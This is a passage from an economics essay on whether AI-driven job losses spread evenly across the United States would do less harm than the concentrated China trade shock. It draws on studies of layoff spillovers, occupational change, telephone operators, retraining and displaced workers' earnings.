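If AI cuts jobs evenly across the country, displaced workers have nowhere better to move, but no single town loses very many jobs. EIG thinks the second effect matters more. It argues that Chinese imports did lasting damage because they hit a few places very hard, and because those places had fewer educated workers than most. EIG expects AI to hit more evenly, and to affect the kinds of people and places that coped well with earlier shocks. It also argues that the Federal Reserve can do more about a national slump than a local one, that heavy job losses from AI would come with fast economic growth, and that a shortage of computing hardware will slow the process.

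### Job losses and normal turnover

Even outside recessions, about 30 million American jobs end each year through layoffs and business closures. Unemployment stays low because other employers are hiring at the same time. EIG cites estimates that Chinese imports eliminated 1 to 2 million American jobs. Even 2 million losses spread over ten years would have added less than 1 percent to normal annual job losses.

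A town loses far fewer jobs when displacement is spread evenly across the country than when it is concentrated in that town and a few others. Suppose AI displaces 1.1 million workers a year, an illustrative figure and not a forecast. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so with an even spread, a town with 100,000 jobs would lose about 700 a year to AI, in addition to the about 19,000 that end each year anyway. If all the displacement fell on towns that together hold 5 percent of the country's jobs, a town of 100,000 jobs among them would lose almost 14,000 a year in addition to the usual 19,000.

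Nationally, the speed of the losses matters, and so does what we compare them with. At 1.1 million a year, AI would displace 11 million workers in ten years. The table shows what happens if the same 11 million lose their jobs sooner. Its last column uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of displaced workers, 7.4 million over three years, or about 2.5 million a year.

| Time taken to displace 11 million workers | Displaced per year | Compared with 30 million jobs ending each year | Compared with 2.5 million displaced workers a year |
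|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.1 million | +3.7% | +44% |
| Five years | 2.2 million | +7.3% | +88% |
| Two years | 5.5 million | +18.3% | +220% |

The two comparisons differ so much because they count different things. The 30 million probably include many short-lived jobs, and someone who loses two jobs in a year counts twice. The Bureau asks people about the past three years, and some will have forgotten a job that lasted a few weeks. A claims processor who loses a job to AI after 12 years is more like the people in the smaller count, so the figure of under 4 percent probably understates the extra burden.

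Both comparisons also leave out hiring. Suppose 30 million jobs normally end each year, employers create 30 million new ones, and AI then raises the number that end to 31.1 million. If employers still create only 30 million, the country is 1.1 million jobs short after one year and 11 million short after ten, the same shortfall as if all the extra losses had come within two years. A slow pace helps only if employers use the time to create extra jobs. If they become cautious and create 4 percent fewer jobs than usual, the yearly shortfall more than doubles, to 2.3 million.

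Low unemployment doesn't prove that employers have openings for displaced workers. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed seen sticking to rate hike next week*). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent because the labor force shrank. Monthly job figures are volatile, so one bad month is weak evidence of a trend.

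Normal turnover is also spread across many occupations. A waiter who loses a job when a restaurant closes can usually apply to other restaurants. But if most insurers use AI to process claims, a laid-off claims processor may not find another insurer that is hiring, even though the national number of lost jobs looks small.

### Damage to other employers nearby

EIG argues that job losses concentrated in one area grow because laid-off workers spend less, which hurts other local businesses. The best evidence on such spillovers comes from Germany. Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, used social security records to study layoffs of at least 500 people at plants that employed about 8,100 workers on average and paid 27 percent more than other local plants. They compared each affected district with districts that had a similar mix of industries but no such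 layoff.

The average layoff cut 1,700 jobs, or 1.9 percent of the district's employment. Four years later, the district had lost more than 3,000 jobs, or 3.7 percent. About 35 percent of the loss was at plants that the layoff did not directly affect. Employment at these plants began to fall only a year after the layoff, which suggests that the layoff caused the decline, rather than a bad year for the region causing both.

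Reduced spending was only part of the reason. The losses were largest at firms in the same broad industry as the plant, and larger among firms that sell outside the region than among shops and restaurants. Gathmann and colleagues think the main cause was that firms benefit from being near one another, because they share suppliers, knowledge and a pool of suitable workers. They model this as

local productivity = (local employment)^λ, with λ = 0.22

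so a 1 percent fall in employment makes the remaining firms about 0.22 percent less productive.

In the formula, spreading out job losses barely reduces this damage. If one of ten equal towns loses 10 percent of its jobs, productivity there falls by 2.3 percent. If each of the ten loses 1 percent, productivity falls by 0.22 percent in all of them, which adds up to nearly the same amount. The effect on spending works the same way. Gathmann and colleagues estimate that each job lost at a firm that sells outside the region leads to the loss of about 0.4 jobs in local services. At that rate, 1,000 lost jobs lead to another 400 losses, whether they are in one town or ten.

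Spreading the losses reduces the total harm only if large layoffs do disproportionate damage, and there is some evidence that they do. Two other studies found no spillovers from plant closures, and Gathmann and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the much smaller layoffs in those studies. This supports EIG's view that towns can absorb small losses, although the studies may also have differed in other ways.

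But a city's average losses can be small even when some districts lose many jobs. Laws (2020), in *Localised Employment Spillovers*, used the near-exact locations of all firms in the United Kingdom and found that a mass layoff's harm to other firms roughly halves with each kilometer of distance. AI could therefore cause heavy job losses in a business district full of insurers and law firms, including at its cafés and cleaning companies, while the city's total employment barely changes.

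The German study is less encouraging about workers who cannot move. People who worked in an affected district were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a job four years later, a far smaller effect than the loss of local jobs. Those under 50 were hardly affected, because many found work in other regions and fewer people moved in to compete with those who stayed. Workers over 50 rarely moved, and their chance of having a job fell by 3.4 points. In an earlier version of the study, Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2014) concluded that mass layoffs seem to have negative spillovers locally but not nationally.

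Moving protected these younger Germans far better than it protected Americans in the Great Recession, but they could move to regions that had jobs for them. If every district had lost 3.7 percent of its jobs at once, the younger workers might have done as badly as the older ones. The study's results for places therefore give EIG's argument some support, but its results for people are a reason to worry about a spread-out shock.

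### What lower interest rates can fix

Much of what people buy comes from somewhere else, so when a laid-off clerk in Ohio puts off buying a car, a factory in Kentucky may lose the sale. These lost sales have little effect on other towns when a shock is local, but a diffuse shock makes every town lose a few customers in every other town. Spending can then fall nationwide without collapsing in any one town.

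The Fed can respond to a national fall in spending by cutting interest rates. Lower rates make it cheaper to borrow for a house, a car or a new factory, and firms that sell more need more workers. The Fed sets one rate for the whole country, so it could do little for the furniture towns of North Carolina while the rest of the economy was doing well. EIG reasons that the larger and more widespread the AI shock is, the more useful rate cuts become.

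Rate cuts are much less effective when employers have stopped needing certain skills. Suppose AI displaces 1 million claims processors and other office workers, and their reduced spending eliminates another 400,000 jobs in shops and restaurants. Lower rates could bring back most of the 400,000 jobs by getting people to spend more. Lower rates would help the office workers only by creating other work they can do. If hospitals are already short of nurses, extra spending on health care mainly raises nurses' pay and hospital prices until more people have trained as nurses.

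In a speech as a Fed governor, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) warned that unemployment could rise during an AI boom without any shortage of spending. The Fed might then be unable to reduce unemployment without adding to inflation, and Cook thought education and workforce policy might be better suited to the problem. She saw weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates as early signs of a transition, but did not yet see signs in national totals.

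Another governor, Michael Barr, described several possible paths in a speech the same month. In the gradual one, mismatched skills raise unemployment until people choose different education and training (Axios, *Fed governor Barr*, 2026). He also described a "jobless boom" that leaves many people "essentially unemployable" (Lichtenberg, *AI doomsday where many workers are essentially unemployable is totally possible*, 2026). By September he still saw no material effect from AI on the labor market, but he urged governments and businesses to prepare (Campbell, *Barr*, 2026).

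In November, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh set out three scenarios for AI, which he called illustrations, not forecasts. In the best one, workers and owners share the gains and the country stays close to full employment. In the second, growth is strong, but automation and the difficulty of changing jobs push unemployment above its full-employment level, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the third, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. Rate cuts are well suited to the third scenario, because spending has fallen, but they may do little in the second, where AI itself displaces workers.

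The distinction is not absolute. When workers are scarce, employers are probably more willing to train people without the right experience, so strong spending can reduce a mismatch over time. Automation may also hold down prices, which would let the Fed keep rates lower. Warsh has made this argument in the past, as Rugaber (2026) notes in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*.

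So far, AI seems to be raising prices instead. Many of Warsh's colleagues blame data center construction for higher inflation, because it has sharply increased demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Saphir wrote that on the day of the weak jobs report in December 2026, traders still expected the Fed to raise its rate to between 4.00 and 4.25 percent the following week. The Fed could reverse course if unemployment rose quickly. But if AI displaces workers while building more of it keeps pushing up prices, the Fed will have to choose between fighting unemployment and fighting inflation.

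### Whether education will protect people again

Workers exposed to AI are much more educated than the workers hit hardest by Chinese imports were. Most people in EIG's broadest exposed group have at least a bachelor's degree, and 18 percent have an advanced degree. The workers most exposed to Chinese imports mostly had no education beyond high school, and only 6 percent had an advanced degree. Rising education levels since the 1990s explain only part of this gap. The workers most exposed to imports were less educated than the average worker of their time, while those most exposed to AI are more educated than the average worker now.

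Workers exposed to AI also earn more than those exposed to imports. About 43 percent of them are in the top third of earners, compared with about a third of workers exposed to imports. EIG notes that high earners were hurt less by earlier shocks. Over 16 years, the best-paid factory workers lost almost no earnings to Chinese imports, while the lowest-paid lost about 1.2 times their initial annual earnings. People who had earned the most before the Great Recession were also the least likely to be out of work in 2015.

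EIG suggests two reasons: educated people are more willing to move, and their skills are easier to transfer. Both depend on other employers wanting those skills. During the decades of the China shock, demand for graduates was growing in other industries, and graduates took about nine-tenths of the net new jobs in the places that imports had hit. An accountant at a failing furniture maker could take a job at a hospital. If AI does much of the accounting at both furniture makers and hospitals, the accountant's skills would still transfer as easily, but they would be worth less everywhere.

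The Great Recession gives some idea of what happens when job openings become scarce. Well-paid men were still better off than low earners, but they had lost almost all of the advantage they had in 2001 in finding work elsewhere.

Earlier automation usually raised demand for education. Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* describes what the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz call a race between education and technology. New machines raise graduates' pay relative to other workers' pay, more people go to college, and the gap narrows as the supply of graduates grows. People could escape automation by studying for work that the machines made more valuable. This stops working if the new technology replaces graduates, because more graduates would then compete for fewer jobs.

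We don't know yet whether AI will reduce overall demand for educated workers, and the example of radiology is a reason not to assume that it will. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that hospitals now use AI widely in medical imaging, yet they are short of radiologists. Radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, judge how urgent they are and explain them, and an aging population needs more scans. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

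EIG's averages also hide many people who lack these advantages. Of the workers it counts as exposed to AI, 17 percent have at most a high school diploma, and more than half are outside the top third of earners. How well-paid engineers and managers fared in earlier shocks is weak evidence of how a payroll clerk would fare.

EIG similarly argues that educated cities tend to attract new residents and have more entrepreneurs who can find other uses for displaced workers and empty offices. But cities grow partly by drawing people from elsewhere, and they cannot all do this at once in a spread-out shock. New businesses would still help, because they create jobs without taking people from another city.

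### Computing power and the pace of job losses

EIG acknowledges that its argument could fail if AI displaced far more workers than Chinese imports did, or displaced them much faster. Replacing someone who works on a laptop might take little more than installing an AI agent. If most of the 27 percent of workers whom EIG counts as exposed lost their jobs quickly, spending could fall enormously. EIG thinks this is unlikely, mainly because replacing millions of people would require a huge amount of computing hardware. Data centers take time to build and face growing political opposition, and prices of information processing equipment have been rising faster than at any time since 1959.

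Hardware shortages limit the total amount of work AI can do, but they may not protect the most exposed workers. When computing power is scarce, firms have reason to use it where it saves the most money, which could include replacing well-paid staff. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) attributes the lack of widespread disruption so far mostly to organizations being slow to change how they work, rather than to the direct cost of the technology. Firms can make those changes without waiting for more hardware.

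The hardware argument is also in tension with the one about interest rates, because the construction boom that EIG sees as an obstacle to rapid job losses is also what many Fed officials blame for inflation. While the boom lasts, AI may spread more slowly, but the Fed also has less freedom to help the workers AI displaces.

### Which policies suit which shock

A moving grant is useful when there is a better place to go. In the two-town example, if only town A had lost jobs, a $20,000 move took four years to pay for itself, and a $10,000 grant would cut that to two. If both towns had lost the same share of their jobs, the grant would pay people to move without improving their chances of finding work.

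Aid tied to places also suits localized shocks. Gathmann and colleagues note that the main economic argument for bailing out large employers, as the US government did with General Motors and Chrysler, is that it prevents a chain of further losses nearby. When a shock hits a few dozen towns, money for those towns reaches many of the people the shock harms. The places most exposed to AI are only slightly more exposed than average, so money reserved for those places would miss most displaced workers.

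Income support reaches people wherever they live, and it keeps them spending at local businesses while they look for work. The main American program, unemployment insurance, replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, published by the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, argues that the program is unprepared for broad changes in the labor market. Many eligible people never apply because the rules are confusing and the process is complicated. Equitable Growth also sees problems in how much of a wage the benefits replace and how long people can claim them. These limits would matter more if AI made some skills obsolete, because learning a new occupation takes longer than finding another job in the old one.

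Governments have often created separate programs for workers who lose their jobs for a particular reason. Equitable Growth (2026) traces these programs from displaced farmers in the 1930s to coal miners and loggers since the 1990s, with Trade Adjustment Assistance the longest-running. A similar program for AI would have to establish who lost a job because of AI. Brookings notes that existing trackers rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in exposed occupations, and have no direct evidence that AI was the main cause.

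This is a good reason to help all displaced workers in the same way. Brookings' earlier *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force* proposes a Universal Adjustment Benefit that would give every displaced worker career counseling, access to training, and income support during the training. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favors programs that work whatever the cause of a job loss. It gives the counterexample of a subsidy for radiologists, which would have sent money to people who turned out not to need it.

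General programs can still give extra help where losses are unusually heavy. Brookings calls for income replacement that people can draw on several times in a career, as well as assistance concentrated on hard-hit industries and regions. A rule could automatically extend unemployment benefits where local unemployment rises, so no one would have to predict where AI will displace workers first.

Brookings also proposes "brakes", rules that slow automation without discouraging other uses of AI. Some states already require a human to make certain decisions, such as whether an insurer will cover a treatment. If such rules spread the 11 million displacements in the earlier example over ten years instead of two, the yearly addition to turnover would drop from 18 percent to under 4 percent. The delay would help much less if employers did not create other jobs in the meantime.

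Income support and lower interest rates cannot train a claims processor to work as a nurse. Brookings therefore wants governments and employers to recruit and train millions of people for nursing and the building trades, which are short of workers and less vulnerable to AI. It warns that training alone does not create good jobs, and many Americans have finished courses with large debts and no work. Such training is most likely to work where employers are already trying to hire, but displaced office workers would still have to be able and willing to do the job.

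## Changing occupation instead of place

How hard it would be for a claims processor to become a nurse depends partly on how much of the processor's skill is useful in nursing. Economists have usually distinguished general skills, which help in any job, from specific skills, which lose their value when a person leaves a firm or an occupation. *How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) proposed an intermediate category, task-specific skill, which people build up by doing a particular task, such as negotiating or repairing machines, and can use in any occupation that involves the same task. A carpenter can use much more of this skill as a cabinet maker than as a baker.

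### Measuring the distance between occupations

In the simplest version, all work consists of analytical and manual tasks. If analytical tasks have weight β in one occupation and β′ in another, then

distance = |β − β′|

share of task-specific skill that carries over = 1 − distance

Someone who moves from an occupation with a weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75 percent of this skill.

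For real occupations, Gathmann and Schönberg used German surveys that asked workers which of 19 tasks they did in their jobs. They described each occupation by 19 numbers, the shares of its workers who did each task, and compared occupations with the formula

distance = 1 − (sum of q_j × q′_j) / √(sum of q_j² × sum of q′_j²)

where q_j is the share of workers in the first occupation who do task j, and q′_j is the share in the second. The distance is 0 if both occupations combine tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tasks in common. The table applies the formula to three tasks, with invented shares.

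| Occupation | Do paperwork | Deal with people | Do manual work | Distance from secretary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 90% | 60% | 10% | 0 |
| Receptionist | 70% | 90% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Care aide | 30% | 80% | 90% | 0.38 |

In the German data, printers and paper makers were the closest pair, with a distance of 0.002, and bankers and unskilled construction workers were the furthest apart. Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with social security records of more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001, and studied only men. Men who changed occupation usually chose a closer one than they would have at random, and they moved to closer occupations as they gained experience.

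Gathmann and Schönberg calculate that a graduate who loses his job after ten years in an occupation would earn about 12 percent less if he found work in a similar occupation and about 30 percent less in a very different one. They base these figures on estimates of what each kind of skill is worth, not on the pay of men who actually made such changes. The figures still suggest that a displaced worker has a lot to gain from finding a similar job.

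### Similar jobs have similar exposure

AI makes this harder, because similar jobs consist of similar tasks and AI can therefore do much the same share of each. In the two-task version, if AI can speed up a share a of analytical work and a smaller share m of manual work, then

exposure = β × a + (1 − β) × m

difference in exposure between two occupations = distance × (a − m)

Workers can then reduce their exposure only by giving up skill. If AI can speed up 80 percent of analytical work and 10 percent of manual work, an occupation with an analytical weight of 0.7 has an exposure of 59 percent. To reduce their exposure to 24 percent, a worker has to move to an occupation with an analytical weight of 0.2 and lose half of their task-specific skill.

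With 19 tasks, the link is looser. A receptionist who is good at calming upset visitors could use that skill in a care home, where AI can do much less of the work. So some people will find a job that is fairly similar to their old one but much less exposed to AI, though many of the easiest moves lead to other exposed jobs.

Secretaries are an example. The table shows their exposure and that of seven other office occupations they might consider, as reported by Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*

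| Occupation | AI exposure | US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants, general | 59% | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks, general | 50% | 2.5 million |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 831,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 229,000 |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 170,000 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 157,000 |
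| Legal secretaries | 75% | 155,000 |

All eight are in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, where exposure is at least 46 percent. Their similarity to secretarial work is a common-sense judgment rather than a measurement, and they come from a list of highly exposed occupations, so secretaries may have other close alternatives with lower scores. But office and administrative support, with 17.8 million workers, has an average exposure of 52.5 percent, the highest of any major occupation group.

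If employers cut 10 percent of the secretaries' jobs and no others, 170,000 people would need work. The other seven occupations have about 5 million workers, so they could absorb them all by growing 3.4 percent. If employers cut 10 percent of the jobs in all eight occupations, about 670,000 people would need work, and the other seven would have 500,000 fewer jobs. Secretaries who lost their jobs would be like Michigan car workers looking for work in Ohio when car sales have fallen in both states.

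Exposure doesn't show whether employers will make such cuts. In a Brookings review of research on AI and jobs, several clerical occupations score high on exposure but low on current AI use. The review also describes it as somewhat encouraging that clerical jobs exist nearly everywhere, because people who lose one might find plenty of others nearby. This is plausible as long as employers adopt AI at different times. A secretary could then move from a law firm that uses AI for its paperwork to one that doesn't yet, although the second job might not last long either.

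### Who could manage a change

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. Their index of adaptive capacity covers 356 occupations with 95.9 percent of American workers and combines four things:

- the savings of the typical worker, not counting homes, businesses and vehicles, and after subtracting unsecured debt
- how well the occupation's skills transfer to other occupations
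- how densely packed with jobs the areas are where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

They measure the transferability of skills from occupation i with a weighted average:

transferability of i = sum over j of (jobs in j × similarity of i and j × (1 + growth of j)) / sum over j of (jobs in j × (1 + growth of j))

Here j stands for each possible destination. Similarity comes from US data on skills and work activities, and growth is the official employment projection for 2024 to 2034. An occupation scores well if it resembles large occupations that the government expects to grow. Manning and Aguirre put the four components on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and rank the results from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 means the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75 percent of American workers.

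In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Marketing managers and web designers rank near the top for capacity. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in highly exposed occupations that rank in the bottom quarter. Most of them do clerical work, and 86 percent are women. General secretaries score 0.14 for capacity, and office clerks score 0.22.

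The number of vulnerable workers depends on details of the method. In a version that Manning and Aguirre published as a book chapter, the index covers 300 occupations, and the vulnerable group has only 3.3 million people. Clerical workers are the most vulnerable in both versions.

Vulnerable workers are also spread fairly evenly across the country. They make up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of workers in 90 percent of the 927 urban areas that Manning and Aguirre examined. The share is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks. In San Jose it is 2.9 percent. Moving to a place with a very different mix of jobs could therefore help few of these workers.

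Workers exposed to AI score well mainly because they have savings and live in places with many jobs. The correlation with AI exposure is 0.59 for savings and 0.43 for job density, but only 0.23 for transferable skills. Savings let people search for longer without cutting their spending, but most studies find savings do little to raise pay in the next job. A dense job market helps less if many of its employers are cutting the same jobs.

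The transferability formula has a similar weakness. It counts a similar occupation as a good destination even if that occupation is just as exposed to AI, except where the official projections already account for that exposure. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from localized job losses. They warn that if AI affects whole clusters of related occupations, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' characteristics.

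The index is also a ranking, so half of all workers are above the median no matter how bad conditions get. It can suggest that a marketing manager would cope better than a payroll clerk, but not that 26.5 million people would find new jobs if many of them were looking at the same time.

### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied how people fare when their occupation shrinks. Their paper, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed about 877,000 Swedes who were between 25 and 36 in 1985. They counted an occupation as declining if the number of Americans working in it fell by more than 25 percent between the mid-1980s and 2016. American records describe occupations in more detail than Swedish ones, and the Swedish workers' own choices were less likely to affect them. In 1985, 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in occupations that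 later declined, such as typist, telephone operator and machine fitter.

Edin and colleagues compared these workers with others of the same sex and similar age, education, earnings and location. Their strictest comparison also required a similar occupation and industry. The men in the two groups had similar scores on the ability tests that Swedish conscripts took. Employment in the declining occupations fell by roughly 18 to 33 percent relative to the others.

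| Effect of starting in a declining occupation, 1986 to 2013 | Similar workers | Similar workers in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings | −5% | −2% |
| Total years in work | −2% | −1% |
| Chance of being in the same occupation in 2013 | −11 points | −4.5 points |

The average losses are small considering how far the occupations shrank. Many people left these occupations, but changing occupation was common across the whole sample, with only 29 percent in the same one 28 years later. They also did not have to move house to change occupation. On average, people in declining occupations were no more likely than others to leave their area, although the lowest earners among them were slightly more likely to.

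The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation did much worse, losing 8 to 11 percent of their total earnings. Edin and colleagues suggest that people who earn little in one occupation often have poor prospects in others too, and take longer to find a new job. Registered unemployment and government retraining account for only about a fifth of the working time this group lost. They may have spent the rest searching for work without benefits or outside the labor force.

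The small average loss is good evidence that people can change occupation when a minority of occupations shrink slowly. Employers could manage much of the decline by not replacing people who retired or left, and many workers could move to similar jobs. In the American records, for example, the number of typists fell sharply while the number of secretaries grew.

Two further results suggest that openings elsewhere mattered. The yearly earnings gap between workers in declining occupations and others was wider during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s, when jobs were scarcer. Edin and colleagues also repeated their comparison after excluding broader occupation groups that contained both declining and other jobs. The estimated earnings loss rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent. One possible reason is that people from shrinking jobs had crowded into similar ones and held down pay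 there, so the original comparison understated the loss. Another is that workers with many similar jobs to move into did lose less.

Sweden's heavy spending on helping the unemployed may have kept losses down. However, an earlier version of the study found similarly modest losses in the United States, though those estimates were less precise. Edin and colleagues warn that machine learning could replace occupations faster, and that the decline they studied mostly spared the most skilled workers.

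### American telephone operators

American telephone operators lost their occupation much more abruptly. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed mechanical switches for more than half of the national network, one city at a time, so that callers could dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that had switched with cities that had not yet switched. They focused on the 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

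Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women who already had these jobs from one census to the next, ten years later. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find them. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighborhood, both in cities that switched and in cities that did not.

Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators at the next census, a third below the usual rate. The effect looks small because most operators left within ten years anyway. Those over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

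The most obvious alternatives, other jobs in the telephone industry and switchboard jobs at hotels, offices and other firms, made up for little more than one of the 8 points. A government survey from the time covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboard rooms. Many had spent time unemployed, and many earned less than before.

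Operators over 20 also became somewhat more likely to leave cities that switched, though some of the estimates are imprecise. In principle, they could still find switchboard work in another city, because AT&T took decades to convert the network. Workers would not have that option if AI displaced them everywhere at once.

Young women who entered the labor market later did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, although operator jobs had made up about 2 percent of employment for young, white, American-born women, and more for teenagers. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid similar wages, or restaurant jobs, which paid less. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They found no clear fall in wages, but few wage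 records survive from the period.

This recovery depended on other employers wanting these workers. In cities dominated by manufacturing, and where the Great Depression had weakened demand, the loss of operator jobs seems to have outweighed the growth of other work.

In an earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross compare telephone operators, who made up around 2 percent of employed women, with cashiers (2.3 percent of all American workers in 2017), office clerks (1.9 percent) and customer service representatives (1.7 percent). If AI replaced only one of these occupations, the telephone operators would be a good precedent. But office and administrative support as a whole now makes up about 12 percent of the workforce in Manning and Aguirre's data. That category includes secretarial work, which grew in the 1920s and 1930s and gave young women an alternative to operator jobs.

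### Does retraining help?

People who cannot find a similar job can train for a different one. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.9 million courses of training that the US government funded between 2012 and 2024 under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, its main program for job seekers. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common trainees with high AI exposure. The least exposed were mostly manual workers, such as movers and packagers.

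Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with similar people who had sought help but received only job-search assistance. Before 2020, workers from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,000 more per quarter if they had trained. From 2022 to 2024, the gain was about $3,000 per quarter. Most of the increase came from trainees moving into less exposed occupations. Training in skills useful alongside AI contributed less.

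An earlier version of the study, by Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025), found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. Moving away from AI was therefore the better choice on average, but for 25 to 40 percent of occupations, workers who moved to more AI-intensive work earned more by doing so.

These gains are large, but they are measured against the earnings of similar people who didn't train, so trainees may still earn less than they did in their old jobs. Someone who used to earn $45,000 could earn $38,000 after training, which is $12,000 more than a similar person who found a job at $26,000 without it. People who complete a course may also be more determined than those who only ask for help with their job search, and matching the two groups on their records can't fully correct for this.

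The timing of the gains from training is another reason for caution. In the earlier version, they came from the most recent years, when employers had the most trouble finding workers. Lahey and colleagues suggest that a certificate may help more when employers have to consider people they would normally turn down. If AI displaced millions of office workers, more people would be training for the same openings, and many might first have to wait for a place on a course. The results from 2022 to 2024 are good evidence that a customer service representative can learn a less exposed occupation, but weaker evidence of how much the training would help if a million others did the same.

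### Work that could take people in

Displaced workers seem most likely to move into care, the skilled trades and in-person services such as restaurants, because much of that work is physical or depends on being with other people. Manning and Aguirre find low AI exposure and high adaptive capacity among electricians, firefighters and health technicians. Child care also has low exposure. But these jobs involve very different tasks from office work, so a secretary who became an electrician would no longer use much of their existing skill.

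A large inflow would also put pressure on pay. As a rough guide,

percent change in wage = (percent growth in demand − percent growth in workers) / η

where growth in demand means how many more people employers would hire at the old wage, and η is the percentage by which they increase hiring when the wage falls by 1 percent. The formula assumes that everyone finds a job and nobody already in the occupation leaves. The table shows what happens to wages when the number of workers grows by 10 percent. The 670,000 office workers in the earlier example would have this effect if they all entered occupations that together had 6.7 million workers.

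| Growth in demand at the old wage | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20% | −10% | −5% |
| 5% | −10% | −5% | −2.5% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These values of η are illustrative. They show that people who have always worked in child care could lose a fifth of their pay even if AI never did any of their tasks. Manning and Aguirre similarly warn that an influx of clerical workers could make child care workers more vulnerable too. If a minimum wage or a union contract kept pay from falling, some of the newcomers wouldn't find jobs.

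The bottom row is the hopeful case, in which an aging population and higher incomes create enough extra demand for care, restaurant meals and home repairs. Demand seems to have grown enough to absorb the young women who would otherwise have become telephone operators. Edin and colleagues also expect that workers moving out of declining occupations have had only a modest effect on pay in the occupations they enter. This is consistent with their finding that wages rose for every group of Swedish workers they examined. Both cases involved a much smaller share of the workforce than is now exposed to AI, and the change in Sweden took almost three decades.

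The pressure would probably be uneven across occupations. Nurses and electricians need long training and usually a license, so displaced office workers could not compete with them for several years. Restaurants, shops and many care employers can hire people within weeks. If office jobs disappeared quickly, pay would most likely fall first in jobs that are easy to enter, many of which already pay badly.

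## What displaced workers lose in earnings

A laid-off claims processor who takes a job in a shop may be out of work for only a few weeks but earn far less for years. Unemployment figures don't measure this loss, because the person has a job. Economists measure it by tracking displaced workers' pay, sometimes for as long as 20 years. They find large average losses, especially for people who lost their jobs when unemployment was high.

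### Measuring the loss

Comparing a person's pay before and after a layoff usually understates the loss, because pay tends to rise over a career. Suppose a group of workers earned $50,000 each before they lost their jobs and $42,000 five years later. Meanwhile, similar workers who kept their jobs went from $50,000 to $54,000. The first group would probably have reached $54,000 too, so they lost $12,000 a year, or 24 percent of their old pay, rather than the $8,000 that the before-and-after comparison gives.

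Researchers make this comparison for each year before and after the layoff with an event-study equation. In simple form it is

earnings of worker i in year t = i's usual level + effect of year t + effect of i's age + loss(k) + chance variation

where loss(k) applies only to people who lost a job k years before year t. The usual level accounts for lasting differences between people, such as education. The effect of the year accounts for growth and recessions, which also change the pay of people who keep their jobs. What remains is the average gap in pay k years after the job loss. Researchers also estimate the gap for the years before the layoff. If the two groups' pay moved together then, it is easier to believe that it would have gone on doing so.

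Most studies look at people who had worked for several years at a firm that then cut at least 30 percent of its jobs. They focus on mass layoffs because an employer who dismisses one person may pick the least productive, whose pay might have fallen behind anyway. These cases are a small part of all job loss. The large earnings losses fall on established employees, and Davis and von Wachter (2011) point out in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* that many job losses, perhaps most, cost people little money.

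### Pennsylvania in the 1980s

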